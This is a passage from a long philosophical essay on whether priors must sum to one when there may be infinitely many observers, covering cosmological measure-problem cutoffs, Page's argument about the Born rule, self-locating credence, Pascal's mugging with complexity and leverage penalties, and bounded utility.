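Suppose infinitely many observers see result A and infinitely many see result B. As with the even numbers in the infinite lottery, the share of A's depends on the order in which you list the observers. It approaches 1/2 if you list them as ABABAB…, and 2/3 if you list the same observers as AABAAB…. The second list still includes every observer, but each B appears later.

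With 300 observers of each kind, the second order would use up the A's after 450 places. The remaining 150 places would all go to B's, and the share of A's would fall back to 1/2. In the infinite case the A's never run out, so their share never falls back to 1/2.

Some orders seem more natural than others. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an infinite plane covered with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person locked in each house. If you count the people inside larger and larger circles, the share in black houses approaches 1/2. Other orders give other shares, but they require ever larger jumps across the plane. Dorr and Arntzenius think it is reasonable to prefer the circles because they are simpler.

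This does not always settle the matter. In another of their examples, houses stand along an infinite road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting houses within ever larger circles gives the western houses a share of 100/101, since there are 100 of them for every eastern house within the same distance. Adding one house on each side at a time is also a simple rule, but it gives 1/2. The method of circles is not available in an inflating universe, because the closest equivalent of a sphere in relativistic spacetime generally contains infinitely many observers.

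### Two cutoffs and a bad prediction

Cosmologists call the search for the right way of counting the measure problem. Most proposals use a cutoff, which limits the count to a finite region and then lets the region grow. The proper-time cutoff works like this:

1. Choose a finite patch of space at some early moment.
2. Imagine a freely falling clock starting from every point of the patch.
3. Stop every clock when it shows the same time t, and count the observers of each kind in the region the clocks have passed through.
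4. Increase t without limit and see what share each kind approaches.

The scale-factor cutoff differs only in step 3. It stops each clock when the distances to its neighbours have grown by a given factor, such as a million, however long that takes. In both procedures, the choice of the original patch should not affect the final shares.

The proper-time cutoff makes a disastrous prediction, although it seems the more intuitive of the two. *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* illustrates why with a toy model in which the number of new pockets doubles at every step. Suppose each pocket lasts 100 steps, with the same number of observers alive at every step. If you count everyone who has lived before some late cutoff, about half of all observer-time falls in the first step of a pocket's life, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third, because twice as many pockets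 have completed their first step as their second. If you instead include the whole history of every pocket that formed before the cutoff, the first step accounts for only 1/100 of observer-time.

In a realistic model, the doubling is far faster. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) estimates that the counted volume might grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10⁻³⁸ seconds. Pockets one second younger than ours would then outnumber pockets of our age by a factor of about 1 followed by 4 × 10³⁷ zeros. Observers may be much rarer in very young pockets, but not nearly rare enough to offset this. Almost all observers would have formed by chance in the heat just after their local Big Bang and died immediately.

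Young pockets are hot, so the prediction can be checked against the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that under the proper-time cutoff, the probability of measuring less than 3 degrees would be 1 divided by a 1 followed by 10⁵⁶ zeros. According to *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), observation has ruled out this cutoff.

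The scale-factor cutoff largely avoids this youngness problem because fast expansion no longer gives a region extra weight. Suppose distances double every second in one region and every ten seconds in another. After ten seconds, the first region's volume has grown by a factor of about a billion and the second's by a factor of eight. If we instead stop in each region once its distances have doubled, both volumes have grown by a factor of eight. A preference for young pockets remains, but it is far too weak to detect.

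*Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) places the scale-factor cutoff in a family of cutoffs that use slightly different clocks. Changing the clock in one direction brings back the youngness problem, while changing it in the other makes most observers Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation in cold, empty space. The paper acknowledges that a pessimist could object that predictions should not depend so strongly on how one measures time.

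The shares under either cutoff add up to one at every stage, and so do their limits if there are finitely many kinds of observation. But each individual observer's share shrinks to zero, as Pruss (2013) points out in *The Measure Problem*. These measures are therefore normalised only in the way de Finetti's lottery was, with a total of one for the whole and zero for every member.

Another option is to count only what lies within a causal patch, roughly the region that can interact with a single observer's path through spacetime. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) uses this method to estimate how much dark matter observers should expect to find. The patch contains a finite number of observers, so ordinary division works, but only because the calculation leaves out nearly all of the universe.

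### Page's two laboratories

The Born rule of quantum mechanics gives the possible results of a measurement weights that add up to one, but it may not provide the missing probabilities. Page (2009) argues in *The Born Rule Dies* that the rule fails as soon as a laboratory has an exact copy somewhere else, which can happen even in a finite universe.

Suppose two distant laboratories are identical inside, so nobody in either can tell which one they are in. Each measures a particle's spin, with a probability of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". For someone who could see the whole universe, the four combined results have probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which add up to one. But an observer in one of the laboratories wants to know how likely *she* is to see "up". The Born rule gives a probability of 8/9 that at least one laboratory shows "up" and 5/9 that at least one shows "down". These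 add up to 13/9 because both can happen.

She could divide each number by 13/9, which gives "up" a probability of 8/13. She could also average over the two laboratories and get 2/3, or treat every result that occurs anywhere in the quantum state as equally likely and get 1/2. All three rules use the same quantum state and give probabilities that add up to one.

Page also proves that no cleverer use of the Born rule would help. Applying the rule requires two mutually exclusive yes-or-no questions about the pair of laboratories, one for "up" and one for "down". When both laboratories show "up", the answer to the first question must be yes with certainty. When exactly one does, each question should have a 1/2 probability of a yes, since neither result is more common. But quantum mechanics allows many combinations of "up here, down there" with "down here, up there". Whatever the two questions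 are, for one of these combinations the answer to the "up" question is certain to be yes, when the probability should be 1/2. One could avoid this problem by favouring one laboratory, or by choosing the questions after learning the state, but Page considers both ad hoc.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal when the state includes universes of different sizes. Suppose the state gives a weight of 1/2 to a universe with one laboratory, which shows "up", and 1/2 to a universe with 99 laboratories, which all show "down". Averaging within each universe first gives "up" a probability of 1/2, while treating all 100 laboratories equally gives it 1/100. Page identifies this freedom to choose a rule with the measure problem. The freedom remains even though the quantum state's weights sum to one, because those weights apply to states of the whole universe rather than to observers within it.

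### A measure as part of physics

Many cosmologists think that one of the possible measures is correct and that evidence can show which. Tegmark wrote that there is "some correct measure that nature subscribes to". Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflationary theory, treats the measure as part of the theory, so observations test both together. On this view, the failure of the proper-time cutoff is an ordinary scientific result. This view is also the strongest form of the demand that a prior be normalised in the world, since a theory would be incomplete until it assigned observers a measure with a finite total.

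Critics reply that the physics does not single out a measure. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) compares the problem with statistical mechanics, the theory of heat and large numbers of particles, where the laws of motion single out a measure and experimenters can check it on many similar systems. Cosmology has neither advantage, so choosing a cutoff amounts to choosing a prior. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) calls the choice arbitrary and counts the widely varying predictions against inflation.

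How much approaches to the measure problem disagree depends partly on the model. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) acknowledges that the problem is not fully solved but reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. In the model it studies, all regions end up with the same kind of empty space, which makes the problem milder than when the constants vary between regions.

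Tegmark has also suggested that the assumption of infinity causes the problem, and that physicists will have to give up infinite space and endless time. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel proposed that nothing exists beyond the region causally accessible to one observer. Either proposal could restore a finite total, because the world would be smaller. Dorr and Arntzenius see no good reason to be confident that the universe is limited in this way.

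Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, consider a closed universe, which no one can observe from outside. Their calculation gives only relative weights, such as that one result is three times as likely as another. To turn these weights into probabilities, someone must specify a complete list of alternatives and divide each weight by the sum. The weights are therefore normalised for a particular question rather than for the universe itself, although their sum must still be finite.

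### Measures as priors

Dorr and Arntzenius think that cosmologists are really choosing self-locating priors, the weights an agent gives to its possible positions in the world before considering its evidence. If a hypothesis implies a finite number of observers, the agent's prior credence in being of a certain kind should equal that kind's expected share of all observer-time. For infinite worlds, they recommend a weighted average of all the reasonably simple measures:

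credence in being F = (weight of measure 1 × share of F under measure 1) + (weight of measure 2 × share of F under measure 2) + …

The weights add up to one, and simpler measures get more weight. On the infinite road, for example, weighting the two ways of counting equally gives the western houses a credence of about 0.75.

This makes the youngness problem much less serious. Suppose an agent gives the proper-time measure a weight of 0.6 and the scale-factor measure 0.4. Under eternal inflation, the first gives the agent's evidence a probability of practically zero, and the second gives it one in a million. The weighted average is 0.4 in a million, which is lower than the probability under the scale-factor measure alone by a factor of only about 2.5. After updating, the agent gives almost all the weight to the scale-factor measure. The evidence would count heavily against eternal inflation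 only if every simple measure made that evidence extremely improbable.

None of this requires a fact about which measure is objectively correct. An agent who believes in such facts can drop its credences about them and keep all its other credences unchanged, so Dorr and Arntzenius consider the extra facts unnecessary. Their own proposal requires judgements about which measures are simple and what counts as an observer, and they admit that these judgements are messy. For example, a measure that counted rocks as observers might be simple, but nobody should give it any weight.

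Pruss objects that the arrangement of observers should not affect anyone's credences. He imagines infinitely many red and blue balls, one of which has your name inside, and you win a million dollars if that ball is blue. You could line up the balls with the red ones at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the share of blue approaches 100%, but this would not improve your chances. That seems right, but this arrangement sorts the balls by colour. The distances between houses on a chessboard don't depend on what answer anyone wants, so it is less clear that they are irrelevant.

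Infinity causes a different difficulty for agents who favour hypotheses with many observers. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2025) derives a rule that multiplies each outcome's probability by its number of observers and divides by the expected number. Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so the expected number of wakings is 1.5, and her credence in heads is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. The rule works only if the expected number is finite, and even a credence of one in a billion that there are infinitely many observers would make it infinite. If a finite number replaces infinity and grows, the credence in the populous hypothesis approaches 1 without any evidence. Barlow mentions this as a known difficulty for the 1/3 answer. Dorr and Arntzenius avoid it because they take shares within each hypothesis and do not give a hypothesis more credence for having more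 observers.

### Giving up the probabilities, or their authority

John Norton argued that the chances of an infinite lottery machine are not probabilities, and he regards cosmology as a real case of the same kind. On his view, if relabelling the pocket universes changes nothing relevant, pockets like ours and much hotter pockets are equally likely, but neither kind has a numerical probability. Dorr and Arntzenius consider the same symmetry and reject it, because an agent with ordinary credences could satisfy it only by being certain that there are not infinitely many observers. If Norton is right, the cosmological constant cannot be explained as a typical value.

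In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) raises a more general objection that does not depend on infinity. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's position. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your credences should reflect the biological process that determined when you woke. But suppose someone who believes he is Dr Evil learns that Dr Evil has an exact duplicate with the same experiences. Even once he knows all the physical facts, he may still wonder which of the two he is. His credences have no such process to reflect, because none placed him in one body rather than the other.

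In Adlam's view, bets on such questions only express what the agent wants. If he cares equally about both men's winnings, he should bet as if the probability of being Dr Evil were 1/2. If he cares only about Dr Evil's winnings, he should bet as if he were certain to be Dr Evil. She thinks rationality requires nothing of these credences, except possibly that they obey the axioms of probability. In that case the agent's credences would have to be normalised, but no way of dividing up the total would be privileged. Even if there were finitely many universes, counting them would be only an intuitive choice.

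This has a drawback, as an example from Dorr and Arntzenius shows. Two theories both describe a finite universe so large that every possible result of a certain experiment occurs somewhere. One experimenter in 20 gets 34.31 under the first theory, but only one in 1,000 does under the second. If you do the experiment and get 34.31, your result seems to favour the first theory by 50 to 1. But if you may use only the fact that *someone* got 34.31, you have learned nothing, because both theories already implied it.

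Adlam replies that scientists usually predict how a system in a given state will develop, rather than whether a result will occur somewhere. The laws of each theory give probabilities for how the system will develop, however many similar systems exist. You can therefore compare the theories by the probability each gives that *this* apparatus would show 34.31.

### Does science depend on the measure?

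Pruss thinks the problem extends well beyond cosmology. He argues that if infinitely many people with your memories are about to roll a 1, and infinitely many are not, you need a measure on these people to say how likely you are to roll a 1. He thinks no acceptable measure exists, so you could not assign any useful probability to the roll or to the outcome of any other experiment. Any scientific argument for infinitely many observers would then undermine itself.

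This conclusion seems too strong for dice. Pruss notes that simple cutoffs give the right answer, since the share of 1's in an endless series of independent rolls almost certainly approaches 1/6. Getting a different share requires ordering the rolls in a way that depends on their results. The cutoffs that disagree about temperature therefore agree about dice, and so would any weighted average of them. Adlam's reply also applies, because the die in your hand has a 1/6 chance of landing on each face whatever happens to other dice. Credences of 1/6 in each of the six faces add up to one without any measure on observers.

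One of Pruss's puzzles does raise a problem for the appeal to chance. Infinitely many players each roll a die without seeing the result. On each of the next six days, a player's name is in a sealed chest only if the day's number matches their roll. Each day the organisers, who know the results, pair the players so that every chest contains exactly one of the two names. This is possible because infinitely many players match each day and infinitely many do not. On day 1 you see Smith and Jones beside their chest. How likely is it that Smith's name is inside?

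- If the answer is 1/6, it is 1/6 for Jones too. At those prices you would sell a $1 ticket on each of them for a total of about $0.33 and owe $1.
- If the answer is 1/2, it should be 1/2 on the other five days as well. You would then pay $3 in total for six tickets on Smith, and exactly one would pay $1.

Neither loss requires infinitely many bets. But the organisers used the results to choose the pairs, so seeing a pair gives you information about the rolls, and your credence no longer has to match the original chance. Nobody sorts ordinary experiments this way. The puzzle is a problem for reasoning about infinite populations, but it does not show that people in one cannot trust their dice.

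Pruss's worry is harder to dismiss when the evidence concerns an observer's whole region of the universe. Adlam accepts that predictions of the constants, or of other global features, may be exceptions to her account. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* describes a model in which inflation ends in three types of region, each with its own predictions for the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The measure determines which type we should expect to live in, and so whether our observations support the model. If physicists simply ignored the two unconventional types, they would also lose a popular explanation of how inflation began. That explanation already weights regions by their volume, so even very rare inflating regions come to dominate because they grow so fast.

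## Pascal's mugger and a prior over all computable worlds

An agent can face infinite totals even if it is certain its world is finite, because it may not know which of infinitely many finite worlds it lives in. Its prior over those worlds can sum to one and still leave it unable to decide whether to give a stranger five dollars. Yudkowsky was working on this problem when he asked whether reality must have a finite total.

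He introduced it in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the version he later preferred, a stranger says he is a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a computer simulation, and offers to save an enormous number of simulated people for five dollars. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a reason to believe in God, but the mugger promises only a finite benefit.

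Nearly everyone would refuse to pay. Yet if one life is worth more than five dollars and the mugger offers N lives, an agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted sum of its utilities) should pay unless it puts the chance that he is honest below about 1 in N. A person can dismiss the offer, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that carried out the calculation literally, since tiny differences between tiny probabilities could then override all its other goals.

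Several commenters replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the same number of people if you pay, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answered that nothing makes their probabilities exactly equal. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference would determine whether you should pay.

### The complexity penalty

A sensible prior might make the mugger's story improbable enough to offset the size of his offer. A complexity penalty halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a million. *Pascal's Muggle* calculates that 332 bits would offset an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. The story could easily be that complex, since a full description would include the laws of the mugger's universe and the workings of his mind.

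But he could offer a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros. Offsetting that would take more than a googol bits, and nobody thinks the story is that complicated. Mathematicians can describe far larger numbers briefly. In a notation that Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a family of programs that shows the difficulty without any mugger. Each program stores and reproduces everything you have observed so far, then simulates m↑↑↑m long, happy lives for some number m. Changing m from 3 to 4 barely affects the program's length but vastly increases the number of lives. Your evidence cannot rule out any of these programs, because they all fit your past observations.

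There are infinitely many programs, so their weights may not have a finite total. If every string of n bits were a program with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, the 2ⁿ programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The usual solution is to use a machine on which no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1.

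Suppose a machine has only the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. The total can never be higher if no program begins with another. If bits are chosen by tossing a coin until they form a program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ. Two programs cannot both come up, so their probabilities add up to at most one. The same reasoning covers an infinite list, such as 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. If the total is below one, the agent can divide every weight by the total to make them add up to one.

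### A normalised prior with infinite stakes

A prior like this works well for predictions. Every hypothesis gives rain tomorrow a probability between 0 and 1, so the weighted average also lies between 0 and 1, but utilities may be unbounded.

Suppose the possible worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and world n has a prior weight of 1/2ⁿ. In world n, your next choice determines whether 3ⁿ people live. The weights add up to one, but the expected number of lives at stake is

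(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) + (1/8 × 27) + … = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …

Each term is 1.5 times the previous one, so the sum is infinite. The agent cannot conclude from this that it should pay the mugger, because refusing may also have some tiny chance of saving people in each of these worlds. Both options would then have infinite expected utility, and the calculation would not favour either.

A steeper complexity penalty, with weights proportional to 1/10ⁿ, would make the terms in this example shrink. But Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that such adjustments fail in general. He considered agents that give each computable hypothesis consistent with their data at least some positive minimum probability, which a computer could calculate for that hypothesis. If such an agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function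 is bounded, because some short programs produce outputs so large that no computable penalty for length can offset them.

### The leverage penalty

The prior could instead penalise hypotheses directly for having high stakes. Yudkowsky at first resisted this. He pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill so many people, since being disastrous does not make an event less likely.

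The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in the comments. A world with enormous numbers of people may be quite likely, but few of those people can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others. *Pascal's Muggle* turns this into a numerical limit. Suppose at most ten people can share sole responsibility for a decision, and at most ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. Then each person's fate depends in this way on at most 100 deciders, so people are responsible for at most 100 others on average. This means at most one person in 10,000 can be responsible for a million people. In general, a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for X people.

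Yudkowsky calls the resulting cut in a hypothesis's prior a leverage penalty. In the example, suppose world n contains 3ⁿ people, and only one of them makes the choice on which all their lives depend. An agent that does not know who it is divides the world's weight equally among them:

credence in being the pivotal person in world n = 1/2ⁿ × 1/3ⁿ = 1/6ⁿ

Multiplying by the 3ⁿ lives gives 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of lives at stake is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

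The rest of each world's weight goes to its other inhabitants. Over all the worlds, the agent has a credence of 1/5 in being a pivotal person and 4/5 in being someone else, so its prior is still normalised. The leverage penalty makes the agent less likely to occupy a special position in a large world, without making large worlds themselves less likely.

The leverage penalty does not work without the complexity penalty. An agent that gives the mugger's offer of N lives a probability of exactly 1/N expects to save one life for five dollars. In Yudkowsky's example, it can then offer a penny for N/500 lives, give that offer a probability of 500/N, and again expect to save one life. Each possible number of lives adds one to the expected total, so the sum is infinite. The probabilities also fail to normalise, because 1/N + 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … grows without limit. Adding the complexity penalty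 fixes both problems.

Hanson's limit does not cover every offer. A commenter under the post imagined a Matrix Lord who runs a long series of simulated civilisations and approaches a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion receives this offer, so such leverage is not especially rare. The limit is based on the assumption that only a few decisions can settle anyone's fate, but a person can benefit from any number of small favours. The mugger could also promise unimaginably intense pleasure to a single person, so that there are no other people to count.

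### Evidence that cannot persuade

A more serious objection is that the leverage penalty may prevent an agent from believing the truth. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky and shows himself at a keyboard, ready to save a googolplex people. The agent started with odds of a googolplex to one against his claim. *Pascal's Muggle* estimates that a century of human sensory data could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^(10²⁶), which is far too small to overcome those odds. The agent can accept that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but not that its own choice can help so many people.

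The same thing can happen without magic. A physicist might find simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run computers and support a googolplex people. Since people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, the equations also imply that we have enormous leverage, so the agent has to reject them however well they fit. This seems a worse fault than misjudging the mugger, because it means rejecting ordinary science.

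Moderate leverage does not cause this problem. If the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and their future depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. A person can get that much by looking around a room, provided that only humans on early Earth have experiences like that.

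Yudkowsky has a partial answer for extreme cases. Suppose the mugger offers to save N lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest. The agent's probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to about a billion divided by N. The agent is still almost certain that he is lying, but the expected number of lives saved is now about a billion, so it pays. Its willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of N. Yudkowsky finds this answer suspiciously clever, and he is uneasy about an agent that pays when it thinks paying will almost certainly do no good.

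Suppose the mugger adds that if his offer is genuine, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Most people who had just seen the sky open would consider betting on that horse. Oddly, the agent would ignore the tip, because it is practically certain that the offer is not genuine, and the stakes of an ordinary bet are not large enough to make up for that.

Yudkowsky says that before seeing any evidence he would refuse to pay, and he accepts that this implies a probability of around 1/N. But if the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and take the offer seriously. The mugger in his dialogue objects that Yudkowsky can work this out in advance. If you give the sky a one in a billion chance of opening, and would then have a credence of 1/100 in the offer, your credence now should be at least one in 100 billion. Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent and blames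 limited computing power. He compares himself to someone who gives a theorem a probability of 50% until a lemma makes its proof obvious. This is a weak excuse for someone who has already done the necessary thinking by going through the thought experiment.

Yudkowsky also appeals to normalisation when the mugger says that no human can be certain enough of anything to assign a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. He replies that if people raised the probability of every arbitrary claim for this reason, their priors would add up to more than one. But an agent could give each of a trillion such stories a probability of one in a quadrillion and use only a thousandth of its total credence. A prior with a finite total must give very low weights to most hypotheses on an infinite list, but these need not include stories with short descriptions. The leverage penalty is meant to make expected utilities converge,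 and a prior can be normalised without it.

### A reality that would fit the prior

The penalties change what the agent believes as well as what it does, so Yudkowsky asked what reality would be like if those beliefs were accurate. The complexity and leverage penalties seem unrelated, and he wanted to know whether they contradict each other. He looked for a model, meaning a structure in which both hold, because logicians can show that two theories are consistent by describing one.

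His model is a version of Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure physically exists. Each world receives (1/2)ᴸ of reality fluid, where L is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and this amount is divided among the world's causal elements (the parts that affect one another). In the example, world n receives 1/2ⁿ of the fluid and each of its 3ⁿ inhabitants gets 1/6ⁿ. The agent's credence in being any particular person equals that person's share of the total. Yudkowsky thought that quantum mechanics made the idea a little more plausible, because the total weight of the branches also stays the same as they divide.

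The fluid can be shared equally only if each world has finitely many elements. If a world has infinitely many, its program would need a measure that gives every moment of experience a definite share. Cosmologists have been unable to agree on such a measure for an inflating universe.

In the discussion under *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky explained that he was using this multiverse mainly to show that the two penalties are consistent, not claiming that it exists. One commenter asked why a decision theory should restrict physics. Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that reality has to converge. Others considered the multiverse untestable, although one pointed out that its simplest version seems to predict sudden breaks in the laws of physics, such as clothes turning into a crocodile, which nobody observes.

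His argument does not establish that reality has a finite total. If reality had no finite total, some agents would be unable to calculate expected utilities, but that would not make such a reality impossible. Consistency doesn't require the multiverse either. The credences of 1/6ⁿ for each possible person add up to one and satisfy both penalties, whether or not worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on all exist.

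Yudkowsky's remark that perhaps only the agent's own uncertainty needs a finite total therefore seems right for this prior. If a single finite world is real, the factor of 1/2ⁿ can express uncertainty about which one it is. The factor of 1/3ⁿ comes from counting that world's inhabitants, which does not require reality fluid. In the multiverse, the agent's credences would also be true frequencies, but the expected stakes would be 1 either way.

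He offered the combined prior as his best idea so far for making an AI's expected utilities converge "over explosively large possible worlds". The AI would also need to reconsider its prior when it found strong evidence for something it had considered almost impossible, but he admitted he had not fully specified this requirement. He first called the problem semi-open, then changed this to "wide-open". A commenter objected that he was patching together two theories that give absurd results when combined, and that with so much at stake he should find out which one is wrong.

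### Why shorter programs should get more weight

Yudkowsky's model requires reality to favour simple programs, and that requirement needs its own justification. In computer science, a universal distribution is a prior that weights programs by their length. One argument for it is that any normalised prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favour short ones, just as unequal weights on the infinite lottery's tickets had to favour small numbers.

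This argument concerns only the agent's total and relies on no facts about the world, but it proves little. It does not require weights to halve with each extra bit. An agent could give longer programs more weight than shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits, and only then let the weights decline. This prior would be normalised, but it would not favour simplicity among any hypotheses a person could write down.

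Another argument for a universal distribution is that it gives every computable world some weight, so an agent with enough evidence can learn which one it is in. But other priors share this advantage, and the agent may never have enough evidence, as Matolcsi complained. The weights also depend on the choice of machine, as Dai complained. Choosing a simple machine seems natural, but if simplicity means having a short program, measuring it requires choosing another machine first.

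One can stop this regress by supposing that simplicity is an objective feature of worlds, which all sufficiently intelligent beings would recognise. Reality fluid could then be distributed according to simplicity. Alternatively, the choice of machine could express which worlds the agent cares about most, as in Dai's preferred reading of probability.

### Moving the weights into the agent's values

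Dai had proposed something similar for individual people in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. He noted that believers in many-worlds quantum mechanics already care about each of their future selves in proportion to the weight of that self's branch. An altruist could treat other people the same way, giving each person a measure that falls with the amount of information needed to specify their universe and find them in it. The measures of all the people in one program's world would then add up to no more than the program's prior weight, so the stakes could no longer grow faster than the prior shrinks.

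In the example with 3ⁿ people in world n, the agent would keep its full credence of 1/2ⁿ in being pivotal there, but would value each inhabitant at 1/3ⁿ of a life. Together, the inhabitants would be worth one life, and the expected stakes would again be 1, just as when the factor of 1/3ⁿ was part of the agent's beliefs. But an agent that puts this factor in its values can accept the evidence for the equations for dark energy and conclude that it can affect a googolplex people, although it will care very little about each of them.

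Yudkowsky doubted that this made moral sense and asked where "this mysterious 'measure'" came from. He asked whether his life would become less valuable if the universe expanded and it took more information to locate him, and whether it would become more valuable if he put a huge, distinctive arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai answered that expansion reduces everyone's measure by the same factor, so it changes no choices. He thought the arrow was a more serious problem, but said it would also raise the measure of everybody near Yudkowsky. Dai admitted that he was sceptical too, but insisted that some discount was necessary because the sums would not converge without one.

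An objective measure would answer Yudkowsky's question. If there were a finite amount of reality fluid, someone whose share was one in a trillion could affect at most a trillion times their own share. A mugger who claimed to control more would be claiming something impossible or implying that the listener's share was smaller than the listener had thought. But there may be no such measure. In an infinite universe that looks much the same everywhere, no place is easier to specify than any other, and it is hard to see what would give one place more reality than another. An agent cannot be certain that an objective measure exists, so it also has to decide what to value if there isn't one.

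The agent could then adopt a finite measure simply as a preference. This makes the sums converge but seems arbitrary, because the agent would care more about a happy life in one place than about an identical life elsewhere, without thinking that there was more of the first. But equal weights would have an infinite total, so anyone who wants to add up value across such a universe has to weight some places more than others.

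### Choosing a policy

The leverage penalty applies to an agent that asks what its own action will achieve. An agent with many copies might instead choose one policy for all of them before it knows which copy it is. Suppose there are N copies of you, where N is huge, and a genuine Matrix Lord approaches one copy and will save all N if that copy pays. A policy of paying saves N lives whichever copy he approaches, so the calculation does not include the leverage penalty's factor of 1/N.

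A defender of the penalty can reply with a more likely world, which also has N copies but no Matrix Lord. If one copy in ten billion meets an impostor, the policy of paying wastes five dollars an enormous number of times, which may outweigh the possible benefit. But there might also be N² copies, of whom N meet genuine Matrix Lords who each control N lives. Paying would then save N² lives and again be the better policy. One can then imagine N² copies who meet only impostors, and so on without end.

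The calculation behaves like the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … seems to give 0, while grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … seems to give 1. The agent's choice of policy depends just as arbitrarily on which world it considers last. So the leverage penalty guarantees convergence only if the agent judges each action from its own position.

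A more practical policy is to pay once the sky opens but refuse anyone who merely names a large number, since paying such people would encourage others to try the same trick. Most people would probably do something close to this. The policy does not solve the mathematical problem, because the harm done by ordinary impostors is tiny compared with even a very small chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives. If people in other worlds reason in similar ways, a bad policy would do harm there too, and the possible harm would be as vast as the possible benefit. But the agent would still have no way to compare two sums that do not converge.

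### Bounded utility

All these problems disappear if there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be for the agent. If its utilities always lie between minus a million and a million, its expected utility under any normalised prior lies in the same range, however many people the possible worlds contain. The order in which the agent adds up the worlds does not change the total. A mugger's story with a probability of one in a trillion can add at most a millionth of a unit to that total.

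A sure-loss argument also supports a limit on utility. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Neel Krishnaswami cited a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with unbounded utilities and infinitely many possible states of the world is open to a Dutch book. A simple example shows how unbounded utilities can lead to bad trades. A ticket yields 2 units of utility if a coin's first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the ticket's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Whatever the ticket yields, the agent will give up that amount plus a fee for a new ticket of the same kind. The agent knows this before the first toss, so it can foresee paying a fee to exchange its ticket for one that is no better than the original was before the toss.

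Yudkowsky replied to a similar example that casinos have limited resources, so one can limit the game instead of the utilities. That works for casinos but not for the mugger, because an agent that takes all computable worlds seriously places no fixed limit on the resources the mugger might have.

Putting a limit on utility can change how an agent ranks gambles, even if it leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Krishnaswami thought that a limit would lose nothing, because one can replace any positive utility f by f/(f + 1), which stays below 1 and ranks outcomes in the same order. Suppose each life saved is worth one unit. Saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of 1,000, and a 50% chance of saving a million has an expected utility of 500,000, so the agent prefers the gamble. After the replacement, the agent prefers the certain option, which has a utility of about 0.999, while the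 gamble's expected utility is just under 0.5.

A much higher limit would leave ordinary choices like this one almost unaffected. At some scale, though, further lives would add almost nothing, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks each life matters equally however many others there are. Few people consistently act on that view. Most would refuse to accept a 50% chance of human extinction for a 50% chance of making an already flourishing civilisation ten times larger, although the gamble would increase the expected number of lives. If their preferences have a limit, their expected utilities converge without a leverage penalty or a finite amount of reality fluid, and their priors only have to add up to one.

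## Solomonoff's predictor, whose probabilities add up to less than one

A complexity penalty is also the basis of Solomonoff induction, which Matolcsi examined as a candidate for an objective prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. The weights of its programs have a finite total, so an agent can scale them to add up to one. The probabilities it predicts still add up to less than one, because some programs stop making predictions. Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means, and the answer may affect how an agent acts.

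### Predicting with every program at once

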